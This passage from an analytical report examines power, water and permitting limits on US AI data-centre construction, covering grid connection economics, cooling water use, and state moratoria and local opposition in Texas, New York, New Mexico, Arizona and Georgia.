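The estimate leaves out the limits of individual power lines, which often stop a particular site from connecting. It also assumes that a grid that has met its past peak can do so again. PJM's auctions make that doubtful for 2028, when PJM will have less reserve than its target. The 76 GW is therefore closer to an upper limit for existing power stations than to the amount utilities could start connecting now.

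Wu and colleagues took the limits of power lines into account. They simulated three data centres on a standard test network for a whole year and calculated the most data-centre capacity the lines could carry. With inflexible data centres, the maximum was 4,635 MW. Postponing work that could wait raised it by 21%, and sending users' requests to a less congested site raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW, with no new lines. Flexibility therefore still adds capacity when the lines have limits. But the test network is not a real grid, and the calculation assumed advance knowledge of the whole year's demand, which no operator has.

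Regulators are only starting to let large users connect without a guarantee of supply at all times. FERC has approved such a service in the southern Great Plains, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid*. In October, however, it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large users who had not arranged matching new generation, holding that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

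McKinsey finds that data-centre companies have shown little willingness to cut their power use, partly because AI computing is worth far more than the power it needs. They would probably still gain by accepting a little curtailment if it got them connected sooner. A one-gigawatt site that must earn $12.3 billion a year would lose about $31 million by giving up 0.25% of its output, or about 22 hours a year. Opening a year earlier would bring in 400 times as much. Their reluctance makes more sense if a site already has a full connection, and so gains nothing from the cuts, or if its owner suspects that the 22 hours will later become 200. McKinsey expects flexible connections, which allow such cuts, to spread where the alternative is no power at all.

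### Paying for speed

Epoch AI has argued that electricity is unlikely to stop the American build-out, because it is a small part of the cost of AI and builders can afford to pay much more for it. At a one-gigawatt site, electricity does account for only about 5% of the $12.3 billion a year that the site needs to earn. PJM's capacity charge would add about $112 million, or $190 million without the price cap.

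Newkirk and colleagues tested how much a company should pay to get power sooner. They designed the power supply for a site of 100,000 H100 chips at 4,317 places across the United States, and compared a grid connection with three off-grid systems: a gas plant with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. Their yardstick adds the cost of delay to the price of electricity:

adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + running costs + value of computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

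Each item is in present-day value, and lost computing is worth $2.40 per chip-hour, roughly the hourly rent of an H100. In the model, solar takes two years, gas takes four, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five.

Excluding the cost of delay, the grid was usually cheapest. In West Texas the better solar system delivers power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users in Houston pay 5.5 cents for grid power. Including the cost of delay, solar was cheapest in 85% of places. If a gas plant took three years instead of four, solar was cheapest in 55% of places, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

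Solar is the better choice because delay is so expensive. The 100,000 chips would earn $2.1 billion a year if each rented for $2.40 an hour. Solar power at 27 cents per kWh would cost about $310 million a year at the site's maximum load of 131 MW, against $63 million at Houston's grid price. One extra year of rent would cover the extra cost of solar for more than eight years.

Paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, four times the normal price, would raise the revenue needed at the larger one-gigawatt site from $12.3 billion a year to about $14.0 billion. Chips lasting four years instead of five would raise it slightly more. The higher electricity price is a burden, but it does not determine whether an AI data centre makes money.

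The argument is weaker for a company that has not yet bought its chips. While it waits for power, it loses the rent but also avoids paying for the chips. At the rents and costs estimated earlier, a fully booked Blackwell chip earns $5.45 an hour and costs $3.06, including its share of the building and electricity. Waiting therefore loses the company $2.39 an hour per chip, almost exactly what Newkirk and colleagues assumed.

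At rents near those in five-year contracts, the difference would be close to zero, and most of the reason to hurry would disappear. In the median location, solar beats the grid only if an hour of H100 use is worth more than $1.61. A Blackwell chip uses at least 30% more power, which raises the threshold to about $2.10. Expensive off-grid power therefore pays only during a shortage. It should attract builders now, but a company that expects a glut in 2029 has much less reason to build a solar farm that lasts 25 years.

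### Turbines, pipelines and permits

Gas is the most popular kind of on-site power. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of leaders in the North American power industry, 65% expected to install some generation at their sites, and nearly 60% expected it to be permanent by 2030, even after they connect to the grid. Of those planning on-site power, 64% would rely mainly on gas.

Developers who build their own gas plants will face the same turbine shortage as utilities. Newkirk and colleagues assumed that turbines would arrive in 36 months, the fastest time a manufacturer had reported, although they cite waiting lists of four to seven years. With those longer waits, on-site gas would be slower than a grid connection in many places. Developers can rent turbines, use smaller gas engines or fuel cells, or take over spare capacity at old power stations, but all of these are in limited supply.

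A data-centre developer that outbids a utility for a turbine gets its own power sooner but does not increase the total supply of turbines. The utility waits longer, which leaves its other customers with less reserve capacity. A turbine shortage can therefore limit total generation for years, even if the companies that can pay most still get the power they need.

McKinsey warns that competition for pipelines could delay gas plants, particularly for data centres that want two separate pipelines in case one fails. This favours sites near gas fields, for example in West Texas. Large gas plants also need an air permit before construction starts. American law gives regulators up to a year to decide once an application is complete, and objectors can then appeal.

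Solar avoids the need for turbines, pipelines and an air permit, but the 131 MW site in the model would need hundreds or thousands of acres of panels. Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a developer could get the land without delay and buy the direct-current equipment, some of which nobody yet makes at scale. Their systems would also leave a site without full power for up to 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. That could be acceptable for some training runs, but not for a service that customers are promised they can use at any hour.

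Howden calculates that to keep their share of the grid at 5% in 2030, data centres would need to get as much as 58% of their power elsewhere, or about 110 GW, which it thinks is unlikely. There is no particular reason for the share to stay at 5%, but the figure shows that on-site power can't replace the grid for most of the industry. On-site power can still shorten a long delay by bringing the first buildings of a campus into use before the grid connection is ready.

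### If the demand does not come

Utilities may also build too much for AI. McKinsey's figures suggest that the surplus would be manageable if only half of the 120 GW of new demand arrived and the old plants still closed. The country would then have 5–30 GW to spare in 2030, at most about 4% of its peak, and utilities could absorb that by closing a few more coal plants. If none of the demand arrived, the surplus would be 65–90 GW, which could take as long to absorb as the one utilities built in the 1970s. There is little sign of overbuilding in PJM, the region with the most data centres, where new plants and upgrades total 525 MW. But PJM's backstop plan shows how overbuilding could begin, since the original target was more than ten times what PJM may now buy.

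The local wires are a bigger risk. A utility may spend $500 million on a line and substation for one campus and spread the cost over 40 years, while the customer signs a 12-year contract. If the utility writes off the cost evenly, $350 million is still unpaid when the contract ends. If the campus then closes and no new customer takes its place, the regulator has to decide whether the utility's other customers or its shareholders cover the rest. Utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have less reason than their customers to worry about building too much.

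Other customers already pay part of the cost of data-centre growth. In a *Nature Energy* study of four American grids, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University found that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion, Arshad reports. They estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6–10% to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. Lower-income and rural households bear the largest burden.

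The $5.13 billion that data centres did not pay is less than 1% of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to invest in 2026. Those companies could afford it, and making them pay would hardly slow construction. The difficulty is in dividing the cost of a line among the customers who share it. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report for Virginia's legislature which found that data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's costs.

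Many states now set special tariffs for very large users. American Electric Power's tariff in Ohio requires a new data centre to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. This protects households if the site opens late or runs half empty, and it deters developers who only want a place in the queue. But the power line will last another 28 years, which the tariff doesn't cover. Some states also require data centres to bring their own power, which moves the risk of an idle power station from households to the company that ordered it.

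## Water: measurements of cooling demand and local limits

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and evaporating water usually removes that heat with the least power. A company that can't get enough water can cool with outside air instead, but this takes more electricity, which is already scarce in many places. Water therefore limits data-centre construction more where the extra electricity is expensive or slow to arrive.

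### How a data centre gets rid of heat

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviews 31 studies and describes how heat leaves a data centre. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the computers, chilled water usually carries it out of the hall, and outdoor equipment releases it. The outdoor equipment largely determines how much water a site consumes.

In a cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air and some of it evaporates. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. The operator has to replace what evaporates, and also regularly drains some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it.

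A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, and no water evaporates. The air must be about 5°C cooler than the liquid going back to the computers, so on hot days the operator may have to run chillers, which use a lot of power. As a compromise, some sites spray water into the incoming air, but only in hot weather.

A closed-loop cooling system keeps the same liquid circulating in sealed pipes, but a site can have closed loops around its chips and still evaporate water outside. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by Shaolei Ren's group at the University of California, Riverside, and others, describes an Indiana campus whose liquid-cooling system recirculates its water. The campus's owner has still reserved about 30 million litres a day from the local utility for the hottest weather.

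Closed loops that release their heat through dry coolers need very little water. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop for 100 MW of computers takes 0.5–1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

AI chips may make dry cooling easier because they tolerate warmer liquid than ordinary servers. If the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler works without chillers until the outside air reaches about 40°C, and few places stay hotter than that for long. However, Han and colleagues point out that air still removes a fifth or more of the heat from liquid-cooled racks, and air-cooled equipment needs lower temperatures.

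### Water withdrawn, consumed and used at power stations

A site's water consumption is the part of its withdrawals that it does not return. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for public water systems. Cooling towers evaporate most of the water they use, whereas households return most of theirs through drains.

Many power stations also consume water, mainly to cool the steam that drives their turbines. The full amount is

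water consumed = IT energy × (WUE + PUE × *w*)

Here, water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers draw, and *w* is the water power stations consume for each kilowatt-hour they supply. Some companies calculate WUE from water taken in rather than water consumed, which makes their figures higher.

### A 100 MW example

Computers drawing 100 MW all year use 876 million kWh. At a WUE of 1.8 litres per kWh, the site consumes about 1.6 billion litres a year, or 4.3 million litres (1.1 million gallons) a day. This is a high figure, roughly what a site with a PUE of 1.2 would consume if it removed all its heat by evaporation all year. Han and colleagues collected 2024 data from five hyperscale operators and seven companies that lease out data-centre space. Their WUEs ranged from 0.06 to 1.36, and the hyperscale operators averaged 0.55. EPRI, a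 research institute for the power industry, estimates that a 150 MW site consumes 1.3 million litres a day, which implies 0.36 litres per kWh.

The table assumes that dry cooling raises PUE from 1.2 to 1.3 and that power stations consume 1.11 litres of water per kWh, a US average that excludes hydropower.

| 100 MW of computers | Evaporative, WUE 1.8 | Hyperscale average, WUE 0.55 | Dry cooling |
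|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 120 MW | 120 MW | 130 MW |
| Consumed on site, million litres a year | 1,577 | 482 | almost none |
| Consumed at power stations, million litres a year | 1,167 | 1,167 | 1,264 |
| Total, million litres a year | 2,744 | 1,649 | 1,264 |

Dry cooling saves nearly all the water used on site but needs 10 MW more power. Generating that power consumes 97 million litres, much less than the site saves. On a grid that uses a lot of water, however, dry cooling can increase total consumption. At 7.6 litres per kWh, the highest American average Masanet found in the studies, generating the extra 10 MW would consume 666 million litres, more than the average hyperscale site could save.

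If the site can get the extra electricity, it costs about $6 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour, less than half a percent of the $1.6 billion that a site of this size must earn. But if the utility can supply only 120 MW, the site has room for 92 MW of computers instead of 100 MW, so the shortage of water leaves it short of power and cuts its computing by 7.7%.

The assumed 8.3% rise in PUE is realistic as a yearly average. Han and colleagues report that one company's mostly dry-cooled data centre in Nevada has a PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than its evaporative one. On hot afternoons the gap can be much wider. The company building a group of campuses in Louisiana says evaporative cooling cuts their power demand by 25–35% when the grid is at its summer peak. If the same held for the example site, it would need 160–185 MW on those afternoons with dry cooling, against 120 MW with evaporation. The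 company gave the 25–35% figure when explaining why it wanted local water, so it may be too high.

### National totals

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres consumed 64 billion litres of water on site in 2023 (cited in Water Education Foundation, *Data centers consume massive amounts of water*, 2025). They expected this to double or quadruple by 2028. Han and colleagues used company reports to estimate on-site consumption in 2024 at roughly 70–85 billion litres, which is consistent with the Berkeley figure after a year of growth.

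Han and colleagues project that data centres will withdraw 300–570 billion litres of water in 2030 if WUE does not fall. That would be 0.6–1.1% of the water that American public systems withdraw, but 4–7% of the water those systems' customers consume. If WUE falls 10% a year, the shares are about half as large. Irrigation accounts for about 43% of American withdrawals, against 14.5% for all public supply, and the highest projection for data centres is about 0.4% of irrigation withdrawals.

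Estimates of the water consumed at power stations are much less certain. The Berkeley researchers put it at 800 billion litres for 2023, more than twelve times the on-site figure, but the total depends heavily on how analysts count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Masanet, who co-wrote the Berkeley report, shows that American hydropower consumes 84 litres per kWh if analysts attribute all the evaporation to electricity. The figure drops to 4.32 if they subtract the evaporation that would have happened without the dam and divide the rest among all the reservoir's uses. Data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. At 1.11 litres per kWh, a rate that excludes hydropower, the power stations would have consumed only about three times as much water as the sites did.

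Masanet combines the highest and lowest assumptions in published studies and gets estimates for 2030 that differ 24-fold. One projection for 2030 relied on power-station data from 1995–2000.

Confusing withdrawals with consumption can widen the range further. The nonprofit Ceres expects data centres' indirect water use to grow by 15–29 trillion litres by 2030, Facilities Dive reports. That is 19–36 times the entire Berkeley estimate for 2023, so Ceres is probably counting withdrawals, most of which power stations return to rivers or lakes.

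### The hottest day

Utilities can seldom move water far, so a data centre whose water use is tiny on a national scale can still need more than a town can spare. Individual data centres withdraw from about 1,000 to 15 million litres a day, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organisation.

A water utility, like a grid operator, must be able to meet demand on the busiest day. Han and colleagues compare users by their peaking factor, which is use on the busiest day divided by use on an average day. Ordinary customers as a group have a peaking factor of 1.5–2.5, while data centres usually fall between 3 and 10. Sites that evaporate water only in hot weather use less over the year but have higher peaks. One planned site in Wisconsin would use about 87,000 litres on an average day, but its owner asked for capacity of 2.6 million litres a day, about 30 times as much.

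At the average hyperscale WUE, the 100 MW site would withdraw about 1.7 million litres a day. With the peaking factor of 4.5 that the researchers use for planning, it would need 7.7 million litres on the hottest day. The latest national survey of spare treatment capacity dates from 2006, but Han and colleagues think the position is similar or worse today:

| People the utility serves | Average spare capacity, million litres a day |
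|---|---|
| 10,001–50,000 | 3.2 |
| 50,001–100,000 | 9.4 |
| 100,001–500,000 | 14.6 |
| Over 500,000 | 35.6 |

The site would need more than twice the spare water capacity of an average utility serving 10,001–50,000 people, and a campus with a gigawatt of computers would need more than twice that of an average big-city utility.

A data-centre company can easily afford to expand the water supply. New water capacity costs $10–40 million for each million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day, so supplying the 100 MW site would cost $20–80 million, around 1% of the roughly $6 billion it costs to build. Han and colleagues estimate the national cost at up to $58 billion by 2030, less than a tenth of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026.

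Construction is slower, and the water project that will supply the Indiana campus should take about six years, so the campus may not run at full capacity until 2031. Finding and developing a new source can take 20 years. Planning is also harder because most companies publish only yearly totals of their water use. Texas, however, is asking developers for their peak use as part of its audit of grid requests, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers* (2026).

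### Tucson's Project Blue

Project Blue is a 290-acre campus in the desert outside Tucson, Arizona. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, originally planned to cool it with reclaimed wastewater. The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025), which presents the plan favourably, gives a power capacity of 400–600 MW at full size and an average water allocation of 1.07 billion litres a year, about what two local golf courses use. Beale would have paid $100 million to extend the reclaimed-water system and used some drinking water for up to two years until the extension was ready. Together with a slightly larger second site, the project would have become Tucson Water's largest customer, according to Government Technology.

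The city's reclaimed water system had access to about 39 billion litres a year and delivered less than half of that to customers. The first site would have taken 4–5% of the unused part. But in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against any involvement in the project, so Beale lost its water supply.

The next month Beale Infrastructure announced a closed-loop, air-cooled design that would use no water for cooling. The company did not ask for more electricity. It told the county that "less energy is made available for computing", the Arizona Daily Star reported. With the PUEs in the example, a 300 MW first phase could power 231 MW of computers instead of 250 MW.

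Pima County made air cooling a term of its agreement with Beale, according to the Arizona Daily Star. State regulators approved the power contract four to one in December 2025 (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). Beale now expects to use 57,000–76,000 litres a day from two wells on the site, mostly for kitchens, toilets and safety, the Arizona Daily Star reported. That is at most 5% of the original allocation for the first phase. Filling the cooling loops will take another 4–11 million litres.

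In spring 2026 the city discovered that a contractor was using its water to control dust on the site, and removed the meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, and some work paused. By December the site was under construction again, and Beale said the first phase could open by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The 2025 plan was to open in 2027 at the earliest. The dispute over water changed the design and may have caused some of the delay, but the campus stayed where it was. The dispute is weak evidence of a physical shortage, because the city chose to withhold water it had.

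### Two parts of Georgia

Newton County, east of Atlanta, had a more serious shortage. In 2025 a data-centre developer asked for about 23 million litres a day, more than the average spare capacity of a utility serving 100,001–500,000 people. The county could not supply it. *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (Horwitt and Raffensperger, 2026), an advocacy guide, quotes a New York Times report that the county is heading for a water deficit by 2030 and that rates will rise 33% in two years. Han and colleagues attribute the increase to future growth as well as industrial demand, so data centres are probably only part of the cause.

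Data-centre development in the region continued despite the shortage in Newton County. By September 2026, developers had more data centres planned around Atlanta than in Northern Virginia, according to *Georgia officials discuss water use amid data center growth* (Ritchie, 2026).

Developers are also moving into the Savannah River basin, on Georgia's border with South Carolina. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 projects there that would need 6,325 MW, including a large OpenAI campus. Closed-loop cooling reduces the water they need on site, but academics estimate that generating electricity for the projects would consume at least 76 million litres a day. Landers (2026), in *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?*, reports the same concern about OpenAI's campus. Gil Shearouse, who sits on metropolitan Atlanta's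 water-planning board, warned his colleagues not to treat closed loops as a "silver bullet", because they need more power, which takes water to generate.

Shearouse is right that some of the water use moves to power stations, but the amount is small compared with the water saved on site. The estimate for the Savannah River projects works out at 0.5 litres per kWh. If those sites evaporated water at the average hyperscale rate, they would consume about 64 million litres a day on site, while the resulting power savings would reduce consumption at power stations by only about 6 million litres a day.

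Moving the demand also changes the kind of water used, because data centres mostly buy treated drinking water while power stations mostly use untreated water. Plant McIntosh, a gas-fired station eight miles from OpenAI's site, has a permit for 265 million litres a day and consumes about 23 million. Its owner, Georgia Power, says the plant can expand without a larger permit. The spare room is probably smaller than the difference between those two figures, because permits usually cover all the water a station withdraws, including what it returns. Tonya Bonitatibus, who runs the environmental group Savannah Riverkeeper, questions where the water for further growth will come from.

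### How much water changes the total

Cases like Newton County and Indiana most strongly support the view that water is a binding limit. Han and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy E3 that within five years water will matter more than access to power when companies choose sites. The opposing view is that companies can solve the problem through engineering, as Beale did, by accepting a little less computing or paying for more electricity.

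McKinsey forecasts 84 GW of new American IT load by 2030. If all of it switched from evaporative to dry cooling, and PUE rose by 0.1, the country would need another 8.4 GW on average, which would widen McKinsey's projected power shortage from 30–55 GW to 38–63 GW. This is a rough upper limit because many sites already use little water. Two of the five hyperscale operators reported WUEs of 0.14 or less for 2024.

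Hot afternoons could be a bigger problem. If the Louisiana company's 25–35% applied everywhere, the same switch would add 34–54 GW at the summer peak, about as much as the projected shortage. Operators could avoid much of this extra demand by storing chilled water overnight or by running fewer computers for a few hours. With a 130 MW connection, the dry-cooled site in the example would have to shut down 19–30% of its computers on the hottest afternoons. Doing so for 5% of the year would cut its yearly computing by 1–1.5%. Warmer cooling liquid would reduce the loss further, though less in places like Phoenix, where summer afternoons often exceed 40°C.

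Water is therefore likely to reduce total American capacity by a few per cent at most by 2030, but it has a much larger effect on where companies build. A small water utility may be unable to supply a large campus that uses evaporative cooling. A county with neither spare water nor spare power may be unable to host any large campus, because a developer there cannot use more power to save water, or more water to save power.

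## Permits, moratoria and local opposition

A developer with money, electricity and water still needs permission to build, which several public bodies can refuse. In 2026 many of them refused or postponed a decision. New York stopped issuing permits for large new data centres, Texas stopped connecting them to its grid, and opponents won almost every local vote on data centres in November. Such restrictions could limit the country's total capacity or move it to places where it is still welcome.

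### The approvals a large site needs

An American campus that plans to make some of its own electricity from gas needs at least these approvals:

| Approval | Who can refuse it | A recent refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, or permission to use the land | City or county government, sometimes voters | Local governments in Georgia rejected rezonings |
| Air permit for turbines and generators | Usually a state environmental agency | New Mexico postponed its decision on Oracle's turbines |
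| Stormwater permit for the building site | Usually the same state agency | Texas suspended 17 construction approvals |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, under state regulators | Texas held back 17 sites that lacked only final approval |
| Gas pipeline between states | FERC, the federal energy regulator | FERC staff objected to the pipeline for Oracle's site |
| Route across state land | State land office | New Mexico refused a route to the same pipeline |

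Local opponents have the most influence over zoning decisions. A county board can usually reject a rezoning because residents dislike the noise, the traffic or the loss of farmland. An air-permitting agency has less discretion, since it must generally approve applications that meet the legal limits. Opponents can still request hearings and appeal, so at the air-permit stage they delay more projects than they stop.

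Developers who choose on-site gas to avoid the wait for a grid connection take on other approvals that can be just as slow. A site that takes all its power from the grid needs no pipeline, and its air permit covers only backup generators.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, called Project Jupiter, ran into several of these approvals at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from public filings. The original plan was to start building in late 2025, open in late 2026, and generate all the electricity on site with two separate gas-fired systems, East and West.

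Under American air law, a plant of this type that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year is a "major source", and its owner has to go through a stricter review, with better pollution controls and a study of the effect on local air. In November 2025 the developer filed a separate application for each system, asking for limits of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for East and 249.97 tons for West. Together the two limits came to almost 499 tons, about twice the 250-ton threshold.

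In December the New Mexico Environment Department replied that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that it could not enforce limits so close to 250. To meet its limit, East would have had to keep its emissions below half of what its turbines could produce while powering computers that run day and night. The department accepted the applications as complete in January. In March it postponed its decisions from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to change the applications.

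On 27 April Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, and these would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The change probably solved the air pollution problem, but the fuel cells needed as reliable a gas supply as the turbines, and all of the gas was to come through one new pipeline.

The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day from 15 August 2026. At 50% efficiency, the fuel cells would produce about 2.4 GW from that gas. In January Transwestern applied to FERC under a fast procedure that allows approval only if no objection remains unresolved. In March the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC's staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern did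 not resolve that objection within the 30 days allowed, so in May FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. Transwestern has since sworn that no workable route exists.

A full review is slower, but it could eventually overcome the state's refusal. A company with a FERC certificate can force landowners to sell it a right of way, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this applies to state-owned land.

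In June Oracle was still telling investors that customers would get the capacity in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029. Oracle's force majeure notice over a New Mexico project, almost certainly this one, suggests that Oracle now doubts it will meet the 2027 date.

No agency rejected the campus itself. The schedule failed because it depended on every agency approving its part at the first attempt, and because changing the generators did not speed up the pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can delay it enough to miss its deadlines.

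### Maine, New York and Texas

The state restrictions of 2026 differed in size and in what they stopped:

| State action | Date | Sites covered | What it stopped | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, bill for an 18-month pause | April | Above 20 MW | Nothing, because the governor vetoed it | Not law |
| New York, executive order | 14 July | Above 50 MW | State permits for new sites, for up to a year | In force |
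| Texas, grid order | 3 August | 75 MW and above | Final approval to draw power | In force, with audit results due on 10 December |
| Texas, environmental order | 21 September | All data-centre projects | Air and stormwater permits | Over since mid-November |

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide ban on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after legislators declined to exempt a project in Jay, a town that has struggled since its mill closed. The state did end its tax incentives for data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

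New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a moratorium by executive order, although the legislature had passed its own bill for one. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the order pauses state permits while regulators write standards for energy, water and environmental effects. It adds that New York had not attracted the biggest sites. Large electricity users, including data centres, have asked to connect more than 12 GW in the state. If 11–19% of those requests are real, as in the three estimates for other places, the true figure is 1.3–2.3 GW.

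The Texas orders mattered more because the state has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. Developers had to report their tax breaks, power and water use, effects on neighbours and ownership, and Abbott said that any project that failed the audit should not be connected (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

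Law firms described Governor Abbott's directive differently. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) said it was not a moratorium on development, while Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) called it an immediate pause on approvals. Both descriptions were fair, because the directive's effect depended on how far along a project was. ERCOT (2026), the state's main grid operator, told regulators in August that 17 large sites had finished every step except final approval to draw power, so the directive stopped them completely.

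ERCOT kept working on projects at earlier stages. It asked regulators to let sites totalling up to 8.8 GW, due to connect in the first half of 2027, stay in its stability studies so that the audit would not delay their connection. In early September it gave utilities a provisional list of the projects it would study together. Sites between 25 and 75 MW were exempt from the pause. In April there were 157 of these, averaging 56 MW.

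BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost their developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is close to the 46 GW that SemiAnalysis considers real in Texas, so it covers roughly the whole serious pipeline. Very little of it could have opened between August and December even without the audit. The 17 sites that were ready will take five years to reach their peak demand of 6.6 GW. If they add equal amounts each year, the order held back about 1.3 GW for four and a half months.

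### What the September order added

Foley &amp; Lardner had pointed out two probable gaps in the August order. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's grid, and a site that made all its own electricity would not need ERCOT's approval. On 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data-centre projects until the reviews were complete. In principle the new order closed both gaps, because gas plants need air permits and large building sites need stormwater permits wherever they are.

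The Texas permitting agency did not fully carry out Governor Abbott's pause on data-centre permits. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). A filing system had been approving some construction permits automatically. The agency then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and asked for applications on paper.

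Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the vote. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Abbott's office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. One of the first approvals was for a gas plant of about 750 MW to serve a SpaceX data centre. The environmental pause had lasted eight weeks.

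The pause on grid approvals is still in place because ERCOT tied it to the audit. ERCOT will report on 10 December, and regulators will discuss the findings a week later. ERCOT had found only about 18% of the first 290 technical models acceptable when developers submitted them, and it will remove projects that fail verification or don't reply. The audit may therefore help serious developers, since a shorter list should be quicker to study.

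### Texas after January

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She can also replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency. Bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on 1 September. A moratorium from her first day in office until then would last about seven and a half months, far longer than the environmental pause.

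She may settle for less than a moratorium. Since the election she has told interviewers that she doesn't hate data centres and that Texas remains friendly to business. But analysts at TD Cowen think Abbott's late burst of permits will harden her party's demands and make an early deal with developers less likely. Because her moratorium would cover new permits, and a large site usually takes 12–18 months to build, it would mostly affect capacity due from 2028.

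A tax change could outlast any moratorium. Since 2015 Texas has offered large data centres a 20-year exemption from sales tax, and 23 state senators now back its repeal. At the state's rate of 6.25%, the $40 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt site would incur $2.5 billion of tax. Spread over five years at a 10% return, that is about $0.66 billion a year, slightly more than the site's electricity bill. The tax would add only 5% to the revenue the site needs, but the owner would pay it again on every new set of chips, and many other states offer exemptions.

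### Forty votes out of forty-one

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and opponents won all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Mesa cites these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The measures included restrictions on development as well as votes on particular projects, so the results did not stop 40 data centres.

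National polling makes the ballot results less surprising. In a Gallup survey in March, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. A summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre found that 61% of adults and 70% of those under 30 were opposed, Arshad reports. With opposition this high, opponents should win nearly everywhere the question is on the ballot, especially since it tends to get there in places where residents are already angry. The votes are good evidence that a developer should avoid a local referendum, but weaker evidence about the thousands of counties that held none.

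Officials have noticed the public opposition. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race after campaigning for a statewide pause on new data centres. Because so many are planned around Atlanta, a pause in Georgia would affect far more projects than New York's does.

### Counting blocked projects

Estimates of the value of blocked data-centre projects run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and sells its findings, also counts delayed projects. Its first report, in 2025, put the total at $64 billion over about ten months, but $46 billion of that (72%) was for delayed projects. Heatmap, a climate and energy news company, has put the total for 2026 at $260 billion.

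Dollar totals are a poor guide to gigawatts unless they separate buildings from chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt for both, $260 billion would be 5.2 GW. But developers often announce the cost of the buildings alone, and at $10 billion per gigawatt the same total would be 26 GW. The true figure is probably between the two, since any list of announcements will include both kinds of figure.

A company that withdraws a project from one county can also apply in the next, which raises the count of blocked projects without changing the company's plans. Some projects on these lists would have failed without any protest, for lack of a tenant or electricity. The lists help show where opposition is growing and how fast, but subtracting them from a forecast of supply would be a mistake.

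Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the cancellations hardly matter. They looked at rejected rezonings in Georgia, the developer Compass's withdrawal in Prince William County, Virginia, and proposals that developers had withdrawn in more than 20 states. They say nearly all were at an early stage, with no equipment ordered and no agreement for a grid connection. They also say moratoria affected places where little was planned. Four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centres, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned.

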